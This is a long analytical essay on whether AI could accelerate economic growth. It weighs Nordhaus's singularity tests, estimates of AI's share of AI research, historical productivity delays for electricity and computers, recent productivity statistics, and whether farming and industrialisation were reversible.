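An estimate as low as Acemoglu's is reasonable if AI modestly lowers the cost of a small part of the economy's work. Davidson asks what would follow if AI could replace people at nearly everything, so the two are compatible. A forecaster who accepts both calculations still has to decide which tasks AI will be able to do, and by when. The last row is also much harder to achieve than it looks from the arithmetic, because nine-tenths of the workforce would have to learn new jobs within a decade.

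### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) proposed checking economic statistics for early signs of a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his model, output is produced by labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and growth rises without limit. With an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, but workers' share of income shrinks.

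He applied six tests to US data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Time until singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
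| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | – |

The clearest negative result was for productivity growth, which was only 1% a year between 2000 and 2014, well below its 1950s peak. Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper, which would raise average growth. Across the whole economy, they were moving it away from those goods, though this slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1% a year.

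Newer data also show capital's share of income rising slowly. Nordhaus found that it had grown by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. He projected that around 2100 it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, the share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120.

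Evidence of faster productivity growth is still weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. It also cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The test for information capital is meant to detect this kind of growth, but Nordhaus measured information capital's share by value, which falling chip prices hold down.

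Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that an economy could fail two of Nordhaus's tests shortly before a singularity. In its central case, capital's share of income stays near 37% while growth accelerates, and in the computer version growth explodes anyway. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is also far below 1 throughout. Rising productivity growth would be a more dependable sign, but it would appear only after the acceleration had begun.

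### How much AI research does AI do?

Machines could begin to replace inventors in AI research before they replace most other workers. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company has not found a sustained doubling in the speed of its progress.

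Weak links could explain why both findings are true. Suppose the 26% of research and development is a share of its tasks, and the tasks combine as a harmonic mean. Even if Claude did its tasks instantly, research would speed up by only about 35%, or about 80% if the researchers it freed moved to the remaining tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if developers hired no more researchers and bought no more computers. They focused on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train an equally capable model. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so developers have had to double their research effort for every doubling of efficiency. Progress becomes self-sustaining if each doubling of efficiency improves AI enough to double the research effort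 by itself.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many test results into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. Each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15% for this gain to double research effort too.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the older one was released in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting it would have required a more than ninefold gain.

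This calculation is rough, with errors in both directions. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineers also speed up only part of research. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19%, above the threshold.

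The threshold could be higher than 15%. OpenAI, another American AI company, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but efficiency is not, each unit of effort achieves less. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's economists describe their estimates as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

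More direct measures are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more progress. They also cite a comparison of research decisions, in which an Anthropic model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Making research decisions is closer to what an inventor does, but 64% is a modest lead, and choosing well between options is only part of research.

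AI research also has slow tasks. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. An AI system that thinks of a hundred good experiments still needs chips to run them. Some improvements also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and progress then slows until AI can improve another.

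Better AI earns more money, which can buy more computers, so growing revenue could relieve the shortage of chips. This would restore Davidson's loop on the scale of a single company. Politics could still slow the loop, as local opposition in the United States got at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might have little effect on total output. AI could become much better at writing code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at nursing or construction. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

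### Did farming or steam replace the inventor?

Neither farming nor steam replaced human intelligence. Farming fed more people, some of whom had useful ideas. Steam engines took over work that muscles, wind and water had done, but people still designed the engines. Nordhaus says that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a singularity would require machines to replace human intelligence. He compares this to flying a plane, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot removes the limit on it.

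Computers have so far been multipliers in research too. Jones notes that they can invert a matrix (a routine but laborious calculation) extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Claude's share of the research work at Anthropic suggests that this division of labour is changing in at least one field, though people still supervise the work.

If AI did replace inventors, the centuries that farming and steam took would be a poor guide to how long AI would need, because the number of inventors could grow much faster. Every previous increase depended on people having children and raising them for many years. A factory can make chips much faster than that, and a developer can copy a trained system as soon as there is a chip to run it on.

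But the same difference weakens the historical case for expecting an explosion. The long-run record can show at most that growth sped up when there were more human inventors, and Garfinkel disputes even that for the centuries before industrialisation. The record contains no example of a machine that took over invention, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments, energy or human judgment would hold one back. The case that automating invention would cause an explosion has to rest on growth models and on measurements such as Cunningham and colleagues', which are still very uncertain.

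If AI only makes human inventors more productive, it will be more like steam power. Davidson expects growth in income per person to slow this century as population growth slows and the number of researchers grows more slowly. In that case, AI might have to make researchers considerably more productive just to keep growth at its current 2%.

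## How long might AI take to show up in output?

Firms usually adopt a general purpose technology long before it makes them much more productive. American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Computers spread through offices in the 1980s while US productivity growth stayed low. If AI follows the same course, it could become common and still add little to output for years. Those who expect a shorter wait argue that people had to fit earlier technologies into workplaces, while AI could do some of that work itself.

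### Why factories waited forty years for electricity

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Fires could spread between floors through the ceiling holes made for the belts.

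The first owners to buy large motors kept this layout and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the weaving did not change. Steam was still cheaper in 1891 for factories that needed a lot of power. Motors spread first in trades such as printing and clothing, which needed clean rooms and a steady speed.

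Engineers later divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The last step, called unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that unit drive did much more than save energy. Without heavy shafts overhead, firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

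According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners waited because their old plants still worked and replacing them would have been unprofitable. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual factories. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, many firms built new plants designed for electricity.

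The table gives average annual growth in American manufacturing, calculated from the figures that Devine reprints.

| Period | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1879–1899 | 1.9% | −1.8% |
| 1899–1919 | 1.2% | −1.8% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 1929–1953 | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The productivity surge of the 1920s was brief and largely confined to manufacturing. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year in that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for three decades. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. But productivity in the private economy as a whole rose only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, and growth in manufacturing fell back to about 2% a year after 1929.

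Higher wages were a cause alongside electricity. Hourly wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. This gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker, and they became more careful about whom they hired and kept.

By the late 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright think American firms gained more partly because their managers were used to high wages and partly because high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. How much a country gains from a technology, and when, may depend heavily on other conditions there, such as its workers' schooling.

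### The computer productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

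*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) sorts their explanations into three types. Statisticians might have missed the gains, especially those from new kinds of goods. Enthusiasts might have exaggerated the benefits of computers. Or the gains might be real but slow to arrive, because firms first needed new skills, new equipment and new ways of organising work. David preferred the last explanation, and had pointed out in 1990 that an observer in 1900 could have said about electric dynamos what Solow said about computers.

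Some evidence also supports the second explanation. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to US growth between 1987 and 1993, because they were still a small part of the economy's capital. This fits David's view too, if the economy was at an early stage. David and Wright reckon that computerisation in the United States had gone about as far by the late 1980s as factory electrification had by 1900, two decades before the surge.

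US productivity growth picked up after 1997, to about 2% a year by the time David was writing, but then slowed to an average of 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The history of computers is therefore decent evidence that gains can come late, but weaker evidence that they will be large and lasting. David warned that a transition can fail, because firms can spend heavily on methods that turn out to be dead ends.

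### Investment that the statistics miss

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) develops a way to estimate part of the output that official figures leave out. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm then moves ten of them to redesigning how everyone works, and output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. Statisticians would count a new building as output, but they largely overlook better organisation and training.

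If the redesign later raises output to 115 units, measured productivity jumps by 28%. This figure is too high because some of the increase is a return on the earlier work, just as rent is a return on a building. Measured productivity first dips below its true level and later climbs above it, so its chart looks roughly like a letter J. The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) describes this as underestimating growth in a technology's early years and overestimating it later.

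Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that US total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 4% in 13 years, so true growth was roughly 0.3 percentage points a year faster than measured growth. Output per hour grew 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and adding 0.3 points would still leave it far below the 3.4% a year of the postwar decades. Unmeasured investment probably explains part of the slow growth, but not most of it.

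A 2018 study found that the effect of AI was still small but growing. If firms are now spending much more on reorganising around AI, official figures may understate current productivity growth. But weak figures alone can't show whether that spending will pay off.

### Do three delays make a trend?

Steam took about 80 years to raise productivity and electricity about 40, but computers are usually thought to have done so sooner. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, calls the delay substantial only for steam and electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that societies have become better at using new technologies, and suggests that AI will probably raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though perhaps not spectacularly.

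The length of each delay depends on when one starts counting. In the table, the delay ends in 1850 for steam in Britain, and in 1919 for electricity and 1997 for computers in the United States.

| Technology | Delay from an early starting point | Delay from a later starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 138 years (Newcomen's engine, 1712) | 81 years (Watt's patent, 1769) |
| Electricity | 88 years (Faraday's generator, 1831) | 36 years (first factory motor, 1883) |
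| Computers | 46 years (first commercial machines, 1951) | 26 years (the microprocessor, 1971) |

The delays get shorter in both columns, which is some support for a trend. But computers counted from 1951 took longer than electricity counted from 1883, so the trend depends on choosing comparable starting points. There is no agreed rule for choosing them. The end points aren't fully comparable either, because the date for steam reflects output per worker in the whole British economy, while the date for electricity reflects productivity in American factories.

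The trend also gives only a vague forecast for AI. In the last column, each delay is 44% to 72% as long as the one before, so the next would last about 12 to 19 years. If it started in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gains should arrive between 2024 and 2031. If it started with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they should arrive between 2034 and 2041. One could also count from the 1950s, when researchers were already working on AI, in which case AI has already taken longer than electric motors did.

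David and Wright think history can show that it is too early to be disappointed in a technology, but it cannot show that a surge must follow or when one would come. The outcome depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet. Their British evidence suggests that delays might shorten partly because late adopters can copy methods that others have worked out. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories caught up quickly. Late adopters of AI might benefit in the same way, even if the first firms take a long time to learn to use it.

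### The case for AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, not years. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI and that it will spread at a pace people and institutions can manage. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

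"AI as Normal Technology" separates several steps that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers improve AI methods, and developers then turn them into products. People have to start using the products, and organisations have to change their jobs, procedures and rules to benefit from them. Progress in the first step can be very fast without speeding up the last one. A model may pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and courts and clients have their own rules about who may do legal work.

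Errors also slow adoption where they can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals, banks and regulators therefore have good reason to test a system slowly in their own conditions, even when it has done well elsewhere.

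Many people may also use a technology for only a little of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They draw on David's account of electric motors to argue that reorganisation takes decades, rather than access to the technology. In University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, the late Nicholas Crafts calls it "quite plausible" that AI will have a similar delay, since a new technology has to improve while firms reorganise and learn how to use it.

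### Why AI might spread faster

One reply is that AI doesn't need a new distribution network. In 1899, about 17 years after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, only 3% of American homes had electric light. Companies first had to build power stations and run wires to each building. AI developers have to build data centres, but they can deliver a new model to existing phones and computers on the day they release it. In September 2026, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people in the world.

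This argument is strong on access but weaker on reorganisation. An office worker who uses a chatbot to draft the same reports for the same meetings is like the mill in Taftville, which had a new source of power but kept its old way of working. This may save time, but the larger gains could require the firm to reconsider whether it needs those reports.

A more ambitious reply is that AI could do much of the reorganising. Electric motors could not redesign factories, so the pace of electrification depended on how many engineers and managers understood electricity. A capable AI system could study how a firm works, write software to connect itself to the firm's records, and train the staff. If integration takes a certain number of hours of skilled work, cheap artificial workers would finish it sooner.

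If AI systems become able to join a firm the way a new employee does, the time it takes to train an employee could be a better guide than the time it took to electrify a factory. An employer who hires an experienced accountant, for example, doesn't usually redesign the office first, because the accountant can learn how the office works. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) expects general purpose technologies to take effect gradually, but thinks AI could become a "revolutionary technology" if it ultimately takes the place of human workers.

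Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that much of the delay doesn't come from a shortage of skilled work. A system that can redesign a hospital's procedures in an afternoon still can't license itself to treat patients, and it can't decide who pays for its mistakes. Managers may also resist a plan that abolishes their departments. The reply is therefore strongest for firms that face few rules and for new firms, which have no old procedures to replace.

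### How many firms use AI, and what they get from it

Business adoption of AI is rising steadily. On the US Census Bureau's broader survey question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half would be using it by early 2031. By comparison, electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of the power used in American factories.

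However, a firm counts as using AI even if only a few employees use it occasionally, whereas the figures for motors measure how much of the work motors did. The share of firms also gives a small shop the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees. Adoption figures are therefore a better guide to whether AI is spreading than to how much difference it makes.

Software is a good place to look for that difference, because AI is already good at writing code and programmers adopted it early. The gains there have been smaller at each step closer to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), downloads did not increase to match.

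A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. Everything else, such as deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing what goes wrong, takes as long as before. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 0.77, times as much work, so the same people can produce 30% more releases. The true share may be different, and some of the additional code may have been experimental or not very useful.

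These results support the view that gains on single tasks lead to smaller gains in finished products. They don't show that the shortfall will last, because firms have had little time to change how they develop software, and AI may become better at checking and planning. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on productivity, but textile mill executives in the 1890s might have said the same about motors.

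### What national productivity figures show

The latest US productivity figures are good by recent standards. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% between the second and third quarters. Growth over the full year, a less erratic measure, was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026).

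| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| United States, 1948–1973 | 3.4% |
| United States, 1979–1997 | 1.2% |
| United States, 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| United States, late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| United States, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Britain, 1997–2024 | 1.3% |
| Britain, 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | about 1.2% |
| Britain, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |

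American growth has clearly been faster than in the 2010s, but it is hard to credit AI with much of the improvement. The period of 2.2% growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023, but ChatGPT had been out for only a few weeks by then, and few firms could have reorganised around it. Annual growth reached 3.0% in 2024 and fell to 2.2% in 2025, according to the CME Group, even though AI systems were becoming much more capable and more firms were using them. In Britain, one strong year has not yet lifted growth since 2019 above its earlier average.

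Productivity figures are also less precise than they look. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of US productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mostly because it found that people had worked fewer hours than estimated. British statisticians changed how they count hours, which raised estimated growth between 1997 and 2024 from 1.1% to 1.3% a year. Each correction is about twice as large as Acemoglu's upper estimate of what AI will add. The US figure for the latest quarter may also change, since RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that statisticians have revised growth in total output from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%.

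Workers received 53.0% of US business output in the third quarter, the smallest share since records began in 1947. This is consistent with machines taking over more work, and Nordhaus treated a rising share for capital as one sign of an approaching singularity. But workers' share had been falling long before firms used generative AI, and it can also fall when companies gain more power to raise prices or hold down wages.

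### Which observations would favour each side?

Measures of what AI can do have risen much faster than output. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic has grown rapidly, for example, while US output per hour has grown by only about 2% a year. A better model changes output only when someone uses it to make something that people want, so a rapid rise in AI ability is weak evidence of an economic acceleration, as the growth of steam horsepower was.

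Slow growth in output is weak evidence against an AI transformation, at least for a few years. People who expect a delay predict slow growth now, and so do many who expect very fast growth once AI can do most jobs. US productivity growth varied by a full percentage point between 2023 and 2025, so an extra 0.1 points from AI would be impossible to see. An extra 0.7 points would take several years to distinguish from ordinary variation, while an extra 5 points would be obvious within a year or two.

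More detailed evidence could distinguish between the two views sooner. The case for slow diffusion would be stronger if AI systems kept improving until about 2030 while releases and downloads lagged far behind coding activity, and if firms still needed years of human effort to benefit from each new system. It would also be stronger if hospitals, courts and banks still used AI mainly for minor tasks after it had outperformed their staff in realistic trials.

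Faster integration would be strong evidence against a long delay, especially if AI systems did most of the integration themselves and the time from purchase to measurable results fell from years to months. Another sign of a shorter delay would be new companies designed around AI taking customers from established ones in many industries, much as plants built for electricity in the 1920s outperformed older ones. If productivity growth then rose above its postwar rate of 3.4% and stayed there, in retail and health care as well as in software, a forecast of several decades' delay would be very hard to defend.

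## Could the earlier changes be undone, and could this one?

People may mean any of three things when they call a change irreversible. A community may be unable to return to its old way of life, even if its members want to. The world as a whole may be unable to return, even if a few communities can. Or a return may be possible but require sacrifices that almost no one would accept. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's term "practically irreversible" does not cover changes that are irreversible only in this third sense.

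### What kept people farming

Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, argue that the shift to farming was reversible at first. When there are few people, foraging brings in plenty of food per hour. As their numbers grow, they share the same game and wild plants, so each extra hour of foraging brings in less. An extra hour of farming brings in about as much as the last, as long as there is still land to clear. Above a certain population density, people therefore do better by growing some food as well as gathering it. If the population falls or wild food becomes more plentiful, they can give up their fields again.

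Farmers can no longer return to foraging once there are more of them than the wild food nearby could feed. Lenton and Scheffer compare this to a ratchet, which turns only one way. Settled families could have more children, who could work in the fields. Larger populations also produced more inventions, which raised harvests further. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate of about 0.25 for the strength of this last effect. If that figure has its usual meaning, an initial rise of 1% leads to a further 0.25%, then 0.06% and so on, totalling about 1.33%. That would strengthen growth without causing runaway growth, so the ratchet must have depended on the other effects too. Their article diagrams existing hypotheses but does not test them against each other.

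Published population densities give a rough idea of how soon a community would reach the limit. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* estimates that Sahul, the ice-age continent that joined Australia to New Guinea, could support at most 0.55 to 0.57 foragers per square kilometre. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) assumes that land can support twenty times as many farmers as foragers. On these figures, a territory of 1,000 square kilometres could feed about 560 foragers or 11,200 farmers. If farmers filled the territory and then lost their crops, wild food could feed only one in twenty of them.

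The community would become too large to return to foraging long before it reached the number of people that farming could support. Suppose it had 560 people when it took up farming, the most its territory could feed by foraging. If its population then grew by 0.25% a year, it would be about 10% over that limit after 38 years.

Both figures are uncertain. The Sahul estimate comes from a model of climate and plant growth, and is much higher than earlier ones. LaPolice and his co-authors took the factor of twenty from earlier work. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* at least supports the direction of the difference, since it finds that farming societies use less land than foraging societies of the same size.

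The same arithmetic gives a rough date for the whole world. The Old World, the Americas and Australia cover about 130 million square kilometres in Kremer's table. At the Sahul density, they could have supported about 73 million foragers. World population passed that number soon after 800 BC in Kremer's series and is now more than 100 times that number. If the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC were already close to the limit, population passed it by about 5000 BC. Between those dates, a worldwide return to foraging became impossible without mass starvation. Small groups could still return wherever enough wild land remained.

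Domesticated crops also made a return to foraging harder. Domesticated wheat keeps its seeds on the stalk and needs people to sow it, so a community that left its fields for long enough would probably lose the crop and have to get new seed elsewhere. But the wheat is the more dependent of the two. Changes to the land may have been a greater obstacle for anyone who wanted to forage. Farmers burned forests to make fields and pasture, and their animals ate the young trees that would have replaced them.

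A community that gave up farming could also lose its land to neighbours who still farmed. LaPolice and colleagues simulated the spread of farming across Europe, which advanced by about a kilometre a year, and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic people. The simulations matched the DNA only if foragers rarely learned to farm from their neighbours. In those simulations, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year, and fewer than 3% of matings were between the two groups. This suggests that farmers mostly replaced foragers in Europe, so the spread of farming there is poor evidence that foragers preferred it. The main model assumes that nobody goes back to foraging, but a version in which children could follow either parent's way of life gave similar results. Within south-west Asia, farming spread without a comparable change in ancestry, which suggests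 that more people there may have learned it from others.

States increased the pressure. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that farming states had three times the population density of farming regions without states, and the states could feed armies from their harvests. But mounted herders from the Asian steppe, though fewer in number, repeatedly conquered farming states or extorted goods from them.

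### Where farming retreated

Farmers brought cereals to Britain in about 4000 BC, but Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that cereal growing did not last. Between 3300 and 1500 BC, people lived mainly off their herds, and the population declined. They built Stonehenge during this period and returned to growing crops on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. Because they kept domestic animals throughout, the move away from crops was only a partial return to older ways of living.

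In *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (2017), Bevan, Colledge and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 30,000 radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland. Wheat became common as soon as farming arrived. When the population fell after about 3500 BC, barley, which is hardier, replaced wheat. Later, people relied more on cattle and on hazelnuts, which had been a staple before farming.

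In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop uses crop remains from Scotland to question whether people gave up cereals throughout the British Isles, and suggests other explanations for the evidence. Stevens has since argued that climate shocks disrupted farming, and that people on the islands and the mainland responded differently. It is therefore fairly well established that cereal growing declined, but the extent of the decline is still uncertain.

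Farming populations also collapsed elsewhere in western Europe. Radiocarbon dates from twelve regions indicate that population rose sharply in ten of them when farming arrived and later fell back to its long-term trend. Some of the falls were about 30% to 60%, comparable to the Black Death. But *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds no steep decline in Central Europe or southern Scandinavia, and *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that population rose overall despite the regional collapses.

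The cause is also in dispute. Bevan and colleagues blame colder, wetter and stormier weather, because the population fell at about the same time in all four parts of Britain and Ireland that they compared. But across western Europe, the dates show little connection with climate. Farming reached Central Europe about 7,500 years ago and the north-west about 1,500 years later, and a population decline followed in both places. This would fit a cause that came with farming, such as exhausted soil or disease, though nobody has shown which.

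Even where one farming population disappeared, another could replace it. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe et al., 2026) reports DNA from 132 people buried in a stone tomb north of Paris. Burials stopped around 3000 BC, and forest grew back in the area. The people who later used the tomb were largely unrelated to the earlier group and traced more than 80% of their ancestry to Iberia. They too descended from Neolithic farmers, so farming survived in the region despite the change in population.

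A few groups may have returned entirely to foraging. The Mlabri of northern Thailand, who number about 130, traditionally live by hunting and gathering. *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* proposed that they descend from farmers, because their DNA closely resembles that of farming peoples nearby. *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand* (Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues, 2018) traced them to one maternal and two paternal lineages within about the past 1,000 years, though from small samples. *Comment on “Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group”* (Waters, 2005) objected that most peoples in these highlands combine farming with foraging. The Mlabri may therefore have changed the balance between the two instead of switching from one to the other.

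According to *Hunter–gatherer genetics research*, the Ache of Paraguay, whose foraging Bowles used in his comparison, may also descend from farmers who fled into the forest and lost their farming skills. Both cases fit the population argument. At the Sahul density, 130 people would need only about 230 square kilometres of wild land.

### Could an industrial society go back?

A family can move to a farm without electricity, but the world's population as a whole could not return to living that way. It was nearly nine times as large in 2020 as in 1800. If the methods of 1800 could have fed no more people than were then alive, a return to them would feed about one person in nine today. Most people also live in cities, which need a constant supply of food and energy from outside.

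Lenton and Scheffer describe how this dependence built up. Cheap coal lowered the cost of goods, which raised sales and profits, and owners invested some of the profits in more mines and machines. Coal and ore were so heavy that companies had to build new transport networks to move them. These networks then carried other goods to larger markets, which made further investment worthwhile.

Particular fuels and machines have been easier to replace than industry itself. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 and is still an industrial country. Lenton and Scheffer report that the price of solar power fell by nearly 90% in a decade, and that in 2022 the world added renewable power faster than its demand for electricity grew. A society can therefore stop depending on coal and still need large amounts of energy.

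Military competition gives governments a further reason to keep industry, even if their people would prefer to live without it. Industrial armies are so much more powerful than earlier ones that a country would be almost defenceless if it gave up industry while others kept it.

Individual regions do lose their industries when factories move or automate, but this doesn't reverse industrialization, because the regions remain as dependent on industry as before. A town whose mill has closed still buys factory-made goods, and some of its people may live on payments from an industrial state. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) describes disability insurance as one of the most important responses to the decline of factory work in the United States, although lawmakers had created it for other reasons.

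A worldwide collapse could force people back to earlier ways of living. Better technology has not always protected people from bad climate. Bevan and colleagues found that it reduced the population of Britain and Ireland at least as severely in the Middle Ages as in prehistory. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people would probably rebuild even after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, but that rebuilding would be harder if earlier generations had burned the most accessible coal.

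Past recoveries are an imperfect guide. Bronze Age Britons could take up cereals again partly because farmers on the Continent still grew them. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no outsiders to supply seed, tools or instruction. But survivors would have scrap metal and books, and they would know that engines and electric power were possible, which the first inventors did not.

### Why hardship did not reverse either change

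Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers in many places, as their shorter skeletons suggest. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers have linked farming to poor nutrition and the spread of disease. The tomb near Paris contained DNA from the bacteria that cause plague and relapsing fever. But the harm varied. In the central Mediterranean, Parkinson and colleagues found mixed trends in body size and diet across the transition to farming.

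Worse health did not stop farming from spreading as long as farmers had more surviving children than foragers. The change was also so slow that few people could have compared their own lives with life before farming. By the time the harm was widespread, many communities may have been too large to return to foraging.

Industrial workers could see the change within their own lifetimes. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages therefore fell by nearly a quarter relative to output per worker. Wages grew faster than output per worker from 1840 to 1900 but did not quite catch up. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

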